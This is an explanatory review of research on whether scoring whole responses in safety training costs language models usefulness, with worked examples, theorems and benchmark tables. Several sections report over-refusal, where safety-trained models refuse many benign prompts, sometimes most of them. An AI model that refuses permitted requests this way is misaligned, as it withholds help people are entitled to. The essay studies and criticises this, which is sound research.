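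On harmful prompts, training without a penalty tends to favour the responses the model already gives most often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. In the household-chemicals example, suppose the model has one adjustable score per response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The first gradient step raises the score of the nine-sentence answer three times as much as that of the refusal, because the model writes it three times as often. The ratio of their probabilities then grows beyond 3 to 1. If refusals had been more common at the start, their lead would have grown instead.

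Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers don't always use an explicit KL penalty, but consider it a reasonable model of practice because training starts from the reference model and rarely runs to convergence, so the result typically stays close to that model. The safety loss can also be infinite. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes it infinite for unsafe responses, so only safe responses have nonzero probability at the optimum.

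### The same optimum, token by token

A model with these probabilities still has to write one token at a time. That isn't an obstacle, because any distribution over complete sequences splits exactly into next-token probabilities. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, explain how: the score of each token absorbs a sum over everything that could follow it. For the safety loss, this sum gives a value function, which rates an unfinished response by where it is likely to lead:

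$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\Big[e^{-L(x,y)/\beta} \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big]$$

The average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. $V$ is therefore a kind of average future loss, weighted towards the less harmful endings. For a finished response it equals $L$. The optimal next-token probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{-[V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})]/\beta}$$

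Each token loses probability according to how much it raises $V$. When we multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, every intermediate $V$ cancels, leaving the loss of the whole response minus $V(x)$. Since $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, this is equivalent to the earlier formula. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived this per-token version for RLHF in *From r to Q*, with rewards in place of losses. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that the optimum is also unique at each step.

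In the household-chemicals example, suppose that both answers open with "Sure" and the refusal opens with "Sorry". The reference model opens with "Sure" 90% of the time and, after the ninth sentence, goes on to the tenth 67% of the time. $V$ rises by 0.06 when the model writes "Sure", from 0.37 to 0.43, and by another 0.57 when it starts the tenth sentence. The optimal model still opens with "Sure" 79% of the time, but after the ninth sentence it goes on to the tenth only 21% of the time. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the 17% in the table. Although the judge gave the whole answer a single score, about nine tenths of the penalty falls at the start of the tenth sentence, where the harm begins.

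Using these differences in $V$ as token scores would train towards the same model, so every whole-response loss has an equivalent set of token scores. The reverse also holds, so the same models are attainable at both levels, provided that the token scores may depend on the text before them. The levels differ in credit assignment, which is working out which tokens led to a good or bad result. Computing $V$ exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation, so in practice a model has to learn its values from examples. Dai and Du warn that these sums usually depend on the preceding text in complicated ways, and that a next-token model must be far more flexible than the whole-sequence score it replaces. They consider large language models well suited to this because a transformer processes all the preceding text at each step.

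Some evidence suggests that whole-response training can assign credit to individual tokens in practice. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between complete summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. They rated each token by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. The erroneous tokens stood out, while the ratings of the others changed little. This result is qualitative and concerns factual errors, so we can't infer from it how reliably DPO would single out a dangerous sentence.

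Token-level feedback doesn't necessarily avoid trade-offs either. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees a correct solution and then gives feedback on every token of a new attempt. They proved that its optimum can favour solutions that resemble the examples over equally correct ones. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, whole-response reinforcement learning with a KL penalty found both, while self-distillation found only one at every penalty strength they tried. On larger tasks, self-distilled models matched or beat reinforcement learning in average accuracy but produced less varied solutions. The difference came from the content of the token scores, which were higher for some correct answers than for others.

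### How shared parameters spread refusal

A model with two weights is enough to show how sharing parameters between prompts creates a trade-off that the formula rules out. Its refusal score is $w_1$ on a benign prompt and $w_1 + w_2$ on a harmful one, and the logistic function turns each score into a probability of refusing. We can read $w_1$ as general reluctance to answer and $w_2$ as extra reluctance when a request looks dangerous.

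The model starts at $(-2, 0)$. A developer trains it on the harmful prompt alone, using the negative log probability of refusal as the loss. Both weights contribute equally to the score on that prompt, so every gradient step raises them by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step adds 0.44 to each. The probability of refusal rises from 12% to 25% on the harmful prompt and from 12% to 17% on the benign one. With small enough steps, training eventually reaches $(0, 2)$.

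| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Refuses benign prompt | Refuses harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start $(-2, 0)$ | 12% | 12% |
| After training on the harmful prompt $(0, 2)$ | 50% | 88% |
| Alternative $(-2, 4)$ | 12% | 88% |

The alternative, $(-2, 4)$, is just as safe and loses no utility, but it is 4 units from the start, compared with about 2.8 for $(0, 2)$, and gradient descent ended at the closer point. If the developer had removed the part of each step that changes $w_1$, as gradient projection would, training would have gone straight to $(-2, 4)$.

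The response here could be a single token, "Yes" or "No", which would make a token-level loss and a whole-response loss identical. Interference between prompts would happen under either loss.

Adding the benign prompt to the training data also fixes the problem eventually. If the developer adds the negative log probability of answering it to the loss, the two loss terms conflict at first. With the same learning rate, benign refusals peak at about 29% after seven steps, when the model refuses the harmful prompt 73% of the time. With enough training, both kinds of error approach zero, so someone who stopped after seven steps would report a trade-off that more training would have removed.

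A KL penalty helps only on the prompts where the developer applies it. On the harmful prompt, $(0, 2)$ and $(-2, 4)$ give identical probabilities, so a penalty computed there is the same for both. A stronger penalty just stops training sooner, for example at $(-1, 1)$, where the model refuses the harmful prompt only 50% of the time and the benign one 27%. If the penalty covers the benign prompt too, the formula holds for both prompts, because the two weights can set the two scores independently. The optimum then leaves $w_1$ at $-2$.

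*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a similar problem with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF on requests from customers. The model got worse at several public benchmarks. Increasing the KL penalty significantly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension. Adding updates on pretraining text, at a suitable weight, reversed the declines on both tests with little effect on the reward. This is roughly what the two-weight model predicts, although InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in general and not only for safety.

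The penalty is sometimes stronger, however. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which describes a family of models from Alibaba, the penalty was enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension with the reward model used there. The Qwen team did not claim this for mathematics or coding, and they also added updates on pretraining data.

### Bounds that vanish when prompts don't overlap

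Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study the two goals in a different order. They ask what happens when a developer takes a safety-trained model and fine-tunes it for a task such as coding. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a complete target answer, and they measure safety and capability by how far this loss is above its lowest possible value, a distance they call a gap.

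In the first case, the developer minimises the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the loss on a set of safety examples, which may differ from the original safety data. The analysis assumes that log-probabilities are bounded and that, for each prompt, some setting of the parameters reproduces the target answers. As printed, the first assumption sets only an upper limit, which always holds, but the proof about safety requires a lower limit. By Theorem 1, the safety gap is at most a term that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, plus terms that measure how much the substitute safety data differ from the original.

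Theorem 2 limits the loss of capability:

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both sets}} \hat{D}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat{D}(x)$ is the share of the safety data that consists of prompt $x$, and $\hat\mu(x)$ and $\mu_f(x)$ are the target answers in the safety and task data. The sum covers only prompts that occur in both sets. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the target answer is a refusal 88% of the time in the safety data and 12% of the time in the task data. The bound is then about 0.76 if every safety prompt also occurs in the task data, about 0.04 if 5% do, and zero if none do. Since the gap can't be negative, a bound of zero means the model loses no capability.

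The proof compares the trained model with a hybrid that gives the task answers on task prompts and the safety answers everywhere else. If the hybrid is attainable, the trained model's total loss can't be higher than the hybrid's, and the bound follows. But the second assumption guarantees only that each target is attainable on its own prompt, not that one setting of the parameters reaches them all. If we remove $w_2$ from the two-weight model, the remaining weight can produce any refusal rate, but always the same rate on both prompts. Suppose the target refusal rate is 12% on the benign prompt, from the task data, and 88% on the harmful one, from the safety data. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is lowest at 50% on both. The capability gap is then about 0.33, even though the prompts don't overlap and the bound is zero. So Theorem 2 needs the stronger assumption that the hybrid is attainable.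 This may be nearly true of a large model, but it rules out any trade-off caused by the limits of shared parameters.

In the second case, the developer trains only on the task but keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of the safety-trained model. By Theorem 3, if the safety loss changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, a limit of 0.1 keeps the increase in the safety gap to 0.2 or less. Theorem 4 guarantees a gain in capability that depends on the size and smoothness of the task gradient. As stated, the guarantee applies even when the permitted distance is zero and the model can't change, so the theorem needs an added condition that the distance is large enough for the step used in the proof. A small distance in parameters also doesn't always mean little collateral damage. In the two-weight model, a limit of 3 would allow $(0, 2)$, which makes the benign prompt worse, but exclude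 $(-2, 4)$.

Despite the paper's title, all four theorems are upper bounds. They limit how large a gap can get, and a bound of 0.76 is compatible with no loss at all. Proving that a trade-off is fundamental would require a lower bound, showing that every attainable model loses at least some amount. Such a bound is easy to prove for prompts that occur in both sets with different targets, since a model can't refuse the same prompt both 12% and 88% of the time. But that loss comes from contradictory data, and scoring tokens instead of responses would not remove the contradiction.

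Chen and colleagues used Orca as their safety data, although it is a general collection of instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning, with answers written by GPT-4. They first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on Orca, then fine-tuned it on other instruction sets. They measured the loss on 20,000 examples from each set, not how often the model refused or gave harmful answers, so the experiments have little to do with harmful requests. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model kept more of what it had learned from Orca and learned less of the new task. Fine-tuning on requests to edit code left the smallest capability gap, while Alpaca, a general instruction set much like Orca, left a larger one. Limiting the distance between parameters preserved the Orca answers well but held back learning of the new task more than the first method did.

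They attribute the difference between code and Alpaca to overlapping prompts. That is broadly consistent with Theorem 2, but overlap in the theorem means identical prompts, and two separately collected datasets probably share few of those. The bound would then be close to zero for both code and Alpaca, and most of the measured gaps would come from factors the theorem leaves out, such as interference between similar prompts or the limits of the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning ran for three passes through the data and adjusted about 8.4 million of the model's 7 billion parameters.

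Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested safety more directly by counting harmful responses to adversarial prompts after fine-tuning on harmless data. They argue that poor optimisation choices, "rather than inherent trade-offs", often cause the damage. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps lowered the rate of unsafe responses, which had been 16%. At least some of the harm therefore came from the optimisation settings rather than the loss being minimised.

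## What whole-response safety training has cost in measurements

Whole-response training can in theory leave benign answers unchanged, but in practice models often lose some utility, and some lose a lot. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have some of the largest losses.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one run they used their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which every answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The share of harmful questions that the model gave harmful answers to fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test fell from 63.4 to 32.5, below the 40.8 it had scored before it was trained to reason.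 In another run they used SafeChain, a dataset of refusals with long reasoning. The average score fell only to 56.3, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

Two other reasoning models of the same size each lost about 15 points on the science test after training on DirectRefusal. One of them, LIMO, lost 8 points after training on SafeChain, while its attack success rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. The SafeChain result isn't a trade-off, because LIMO's accuracy fell without any gain in safety.

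Huang and colleagues named this loss the "safety tax" and concluded that it seems unavoidable when developers train a model first to reason and then to be safe. Wang and colleagues use the word "inevitably" in their definition of the term and add that known remedies still leave a slight loss. But the 2025 experiment is weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. Its safety data contained no mathematics and no benign prompts, so training never penalised the model for forgetting how to reason. The target was always a refusal, and training could change every parameter. Any of these choices, rather than the scoring of whole responses, might have caused the loss.

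### The same loss with different data

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training data. They suspected that a model loses reasoning ability by imitating text it would not have written itself. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, restate each training answer in its own words, then fine-tuned it on the restated answers with the same loss and settings. They did this for DirectRefusal and for two datasets with longer safety reasoning, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

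| Training data | Reasoning, original answers | Reasoning, restated answers | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, restating the answers recovered about 30 of the 39 lost points but lowered safety by 3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the text of the answers. In a further test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of restated answers increased from 0% to 100%.

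Still, reasoning scores remained 9 to 16 points below their original level, and restating the answers helped little with STAR-1. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version similarly fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal answers and to 60.1 with restated ones. The remaining loss is probably the paper's best evidence for a persistent trade-off, because restating the answers was designed to remove it.

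The remaining loss shrinks or disappears when training changes less of the model. Xie and colleagues also trained on restated DirectRefusal answers with QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The model gave safe responses to 98.7% of harmful prompts and scored 59.2 on reasoning, slightly higher than before. We can learn little from the matching run on the original answers, because its scores on three safety tests are identical to the untrained model's, so the training may have had no effect.

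*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, LoRA, to train Qwen3 models on the original DirectRefusal answers. It also measured over-refusal with XSTest, whose benign prompts contain alarming words.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 45.0 | 40.6 | 5.2% | 83.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 64.9 | 64.0 | 1.2% | 61.6% |
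| 4 billion | 74.5 | 74.3 | 0.8% | 32.0% |

The largest of these models kept its reasoning almost intact but refused about a third of the benign prompts. Reasoning tests alone would have missed this loss of utility. The safety gain was also too small to justify the loss, since the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell only from 38% to 33%.

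Lee and colleagues got much better results by changing the data again. They told each model that a harmful prompt was harmful and to refuse it, kept the answers that passed a safety filter, and added the model's own answers to benign prompts. After this training, the smallest model refused 6.4% of the XSTest prompts and scored 44.0 on reasoning. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 40%, slightly lower than with DirectRefusal, but DirectRefusal was much safer on another test, StrongReject.

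### One safety score per response

All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning, which is only partly a whole-response method. The baselines in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) are a purer case. They are small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The reward was a single judgement of whether the response was safe.

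PPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score from 44.0 to 83.5 and lowered its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge from 65.5 to 62.1. GRPO raised the safety score to 78.7 and lowered the average on those tests to 61.8. With either method, the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models lost 0.9 to 1.9 points on the same tests.

These smaller losses might be noise. One of the five tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single answer moves the average by 0.7 points. The loss at 7 billion parameters is harder to dismiss, since about half of the drop under PPO came from one coding test, where the score fell from 39.8 to 31.3. This model lost 3 or 4 points when trained with a reward that scored only the safety of whole responses, while s1.1-7B lost 39 when trained to imitate fixed refusals. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ,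 but it doesn't suggest that using a single score per response is the most damaging part of safety training.

### Refusing benign prompts

Sun, Liu and colleagues also measured over-refusal with and without benign training data. Their method scores a model's safety reasoning, harmlessness, consistency and usefulness separately, then adds the scores into one reward for each response. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 3% of benign XSTest prompts. After training without benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, it refused 42%. When they included such prompts and rewarded the model for answering them, it refused 10%.

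Across three over-refusal tests, safety training raised the average refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7% without the benign prompts and to 22.3% with them. Adding the benign prompts removed more than half of the extra refusals, but the model still refused nearly five times as often as it had before safety training. Adding them also lowered the average safety score from 99.0 to 96.0.

A small amount of safety training can cause over-refusal. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the model then answered only 51.8% of XSTest's benign prompts, down from 100%. A thousand examples lowered that slightly further, to 49.8%. With R1-ACT, more safety training reduced over-refusal. The model answered 43.8% of the benign prompts after training on ten examples, all of them harmful, and 81.2% after training on the full 959, which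 teach it to assess whether a request is harmful before responding. This is hard to explain if each update simply makes a model more cautious in every context.

Released models refuse far less than most of these experimental ones. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. This is done without further training, by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and adjusting the weights so that they no longer add activity in that direction. The table gives the percentage of benign English prompts that each model refused, with the altered version in brackets. OR-Bench contains benign prompts that look toxic, and OR-Bench-Hard contains those closest to the boundary of what a model should refuse.

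| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 (8) | 1 (1) | 10 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 (7) | 1 (0) | 12 (1) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15 (1) | 1 (0) | 22 (0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 (2) | 3 (0) | 17 (0) |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so differences of one or two points mean little. But on OR-Bench-Hard, all four models refused clearly more often than their altered versions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their refusal rates may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026. The rates do show that over-refusal continued after the early chat models, mostly on prompts near the boundary.

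### The cost in other languages

Safety training can also make a model's answers vaguer when it complies with a request. To measure this, Yoon and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether the original model or the altered version gave the more helpful response to a benign prompt. They define "safety cost" as the altered version's win rate, so 50% means the two are equally helpful and a higher value means the altered version is more helpful.

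In English, the averages over the three benchmarks were about 50% for Llama, 41% for Qwen3, 28% for Qwen2.5 and 18% for Gemma. By this measure, safety training did not make Llama less helpful overall, and the other three models were more helpful with it. The original Gemma refused 15 of the XSTest prompts and the altered version refused only 1, yet the judge still usually preferred the original. This may be partly because removing refusals slightly damages a model. Gemma's score on a set of ordinary English tasks fell from 75.6 to 73.2.

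Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the altered version's win rate was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. Response length explains some of this, but gaps of 13.3 and 8.0 points remained among pairs of similar length. On ordinary prompts that don't sound dangerous, the gap shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5. So speakers of other languages seem to lose more from these two models' safety training, mainly when they ask about sensitive subjects.

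The pattern isn't universal. Llama's gap was only 0.6 points, and Qwen3's was 10.3 points in the opposite direction. Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that doesn't take effect outside English. That explanation fits poorly with their own figures. Qwen3's original version gave 72 percentage points fewer unsafe responses than its altered version in English, and 65 to 72 points fewer in each of the other languages.

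Comparing released models cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, since developers choose both. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained a matched pair from the base version of Qwen3-8B. Both models learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, plus 20,000 more ordinary instructions for one and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. The model without safety data won 57.9% of the judge's comparisons in English, but only 39.5% to 43.8% in the four other languages tested. The English result is good evidence that the safety data made responses modestly worse, but because the two models differ only in their data, the comparison doesn't show what another loss would have done.

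### Reward models trained on two goals

In RLHF, a conflict between helpfulness and safety could begin in the reward model. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, models that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness (rank correlation −0.57). But the models differed in data and design, so this correlation cannot show that a single reward model is unable to score well on both.

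Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran a controlled comparison of 54 reward models. They trained six small base models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on the helpfulness part of the human preference dataset HH-RLHF, the harmlessness part, or both, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured how often each reward model scored the right response highest.

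| Test | Helpful data only | Harmless data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| XSTest prompts to refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest prompts to answer | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Average of the two XSTest rows | 51% | 52% | 75% |

On the helpfulness tests, the jointly trained model scored within about a point of the helpful specialist. It fell short of the harmless specialist on requests that a model should refuse, and far short on one set of dangerous requests, where it ranked the refusal higher 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the specialist. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness interfere with each other.

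The XSTest rows complicate that conclusion. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on prompts that should be refused and 0% on prompts that should be answered, averaging 50%, and neither specialist does much better. Each has mostly learned to prefer one kind of response regardless of the prompt, while the jointly trained models can often tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A specialist's score on the prompts that suit it is therefore a poor standard for judging other reward models. The failure on dangerous requests is still real, because choosing at random would have scored higher.

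Some of the interference may come from limited capacity. In the SmolLM2 family, the joint model's validation accuracy was about 6 points below that of both specialists at 135 million parameters, but only about 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models, all smaller than the largest SmolLM2, showed no such trend.

There is also direct evidence of competition over shared parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the most active neurons in each specialist were common to both, against 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the joint model lowered its score on the safety tests by 10 points, while switching off those specific to either goal lowered it by about 1 point at most. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the joint model, the two copies tended to push its safety results in opposite directions, with little sign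 of this on the helpfulness tests.

### The closest comparison with token-level training

None of these studies compares a whole-response loss with a token-level loss on the same responses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its baseline is Lee and colleagues' method, which trains a model on a fixed set of its own filtered answers. In the alternative, the model writes fresh answers throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, which also receives an instruction to refuse harmful prompts or help with benign ones, supplies a target probability for every possible next token at each point in those answers.

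Both methods draw prompts from the same pool and train all the parameters. Fu and colleagues report a better balance of safety and reasoning for the token-by-token version in all five models they tested. The two smallest models gained the most, 8.85 and 5.49 points.

But several things changed at once. The model trained on its current answers instead of old ones, and the frozen copy provided probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead of a single correct token. The instructions differed too, because Fu and colleagues searched 30 candidates for the one that most often turned unsafe answers into safe ones. The baseline uses supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't a clean example of whole-response scoring either. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to training on current answers, which whole-response reinforcement learning also does.

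A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same responses for the same number of updates. A grader would mark the harmful tokens in each response, and one copy would receive those marks while the other received only their total.

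## Whether better whole-response objectives remove the cost

Another way to test the case against whole-response losses is to keep the single score but change what earns a high one. If models then become more useful at the same level of safety, at least part of the earlier drop in usefulness came from what training rewarded. Several groups have tried this, some with a new reward and others with a new way of using preference data.

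### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI changed its reward in this way for GPT-5. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned to either comply in full or refuse, depending on the prompt. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They asked o3 for the electrical details of setting off a firework compound from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same figures more bluntly. o3 had responded to the apparent intent, even though the information was equally dangerous both times.

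Safe-completion training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model consults a written safety policy and then chooses one of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance where the details would be risky, and otherwise refuses with a reason and some safer alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning scores each final response for helpfulness, $h$, and safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two:

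$$r = h \times s$$

A response can score as helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something else. The invented scores below show how this scoring differs from rewarding a refusal when the user asks a dual-use question that the old policy would have refused.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
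| Full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The product still gives the whole response a single score, but it favours the answer that leaves out only the dangerous part, which is what Mei and colleagues wanted redaction to achieve. It doesn't enforce a strict safety limit, however. If the best fully safe response had a helpfulness of only 0.4, a borderline response with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.5 would score higher.

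To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained one, and its safe responses were slightly more helpful. On benign prompts, it was about as safe and again slightly more helpful. The gain in helpfulness was largest on malicious prompts, at more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4.

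That last gain is weak evidence about lost utility. The scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain 2 points while still withholding what the person asked for. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are more relevant to that question.

Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point without reducing safety.

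GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers to the biology prompts were also less severe, with 14.7% posing a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in much besides their safety training.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that some of the utility lost to refusal training could have been kept without token-level methods. It doesn't show that multiplying the scores caused the improvement, because the example answers also changed and OpenAI had revised its policy to allow general information that models used to refuse. It also doesn't show how much utility is still lost, because both versions had safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of later post-training research that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

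### A safety threshold and its price

Instead of multiplying safety and helpfulness, a developer can set a minimum level of safety and make the model as helpful as possible above it. Let $r$ be a helpfulness score and $g$ a safety score for a complete response. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the problem as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] \ge b$$

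The model's average safety must exceed the reference model's by at least $b$. The usual way to meet this constraint is to weight safety by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and train on the combined score $r + \lambda g$. If $\lambda$ is 2, a point of safety counts as much as two points of helpfulness. The right weight is zero if the most helpful model is already safe enough. Otherwise it is just high enough for the model to reach the threshold.

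The right value of $\lambda$, the weight on harm, is hard to find. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then alternates between updating the language model and adjusting $\lambda$. This takes a lot of computing power and is often unstable.

Huang, Li and colleagues avoid the alternation by using the closed-form optimum, which gives the best model's probabilities for any $\lambda$. Their method, MoCAN, first samples responses from the reference model and scores them for helpfulness and safety. It then finds the $\lambda$ that minimises

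$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r + \lambda\,(g - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] - b)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This function is convex, and its slope at any $\lambda$ is the amount by which the best model for that $\lambda$ would exceed the safety threshold. If the minimum is at a positive $\lambda$, the slope there is zero and the model exactly meets the threshold. MoCAN can therefore find $\lambda$ before training the language model. It then uses $r + \lambda g$ to label pairs of responses and trains the model once with DPO.

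The answer about household chemicals shows the effect of the weight on safety. Suppose the full ten-sentence answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0, the nine sound sentences alone have a helpfulness of 0.8 and a safety of 1, and a refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a safety of 1. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.5 and the developer wants 90% of responses to be safe, up from 40% in the reference model.

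| Response | Reference model | Best model, $\lambda = 0$ | Best model, $\lambda \approx 1.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences | 60.0% | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| The nine sound sentences | 30.0% | 24.7% | 84.3% |
| A refusal | 10.0% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

When safety has no weight in the objective, training makes the dangerous answer more common because it scores highest for helpfulness. At a weight of about 1.6, the nine-sentence answer becomes dominant instead, and the model refuses less often than the reference model did. Training on a whole-response score can therefore make a model safer without making it refuse more.

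### Doing without reward and cost models

MoCAN needs separate models to score helpfulness and safety. Other methods train directly on pairs of responses labelled for which response is more helpful and whether each is safe.

BFPO, the method in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025), turns these labels into a target for each pair, as follows.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
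|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

As in DPO, let $h(y)$ be the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model. With $y_1$ as the more helpful response and $\tau$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the loss is

$$\left(h(y_1) - h(y_2) - \frac{\text{target}}{\tau}\right)^2$$

A positive target raises the likelihood of the more helpful response relative to the other, and a negative target lowers it. Zhang and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to training on a reward that adds a constant to a safety score and to a helpfulness score, then multiplies the two. That reward therefore resembles OpenAI's, although BFPO never computes it.

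They trained Mistral-7B, an open model, with several losses. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. They measured safety as the share of responses that were harmless when the prompt invited a harmful one. IPO is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss.

| Data and loss | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data, DPO | 11.0 | 62.9% |
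| Safety data, DPO | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| Both, DPO | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| Both, IPO | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| Both, BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |

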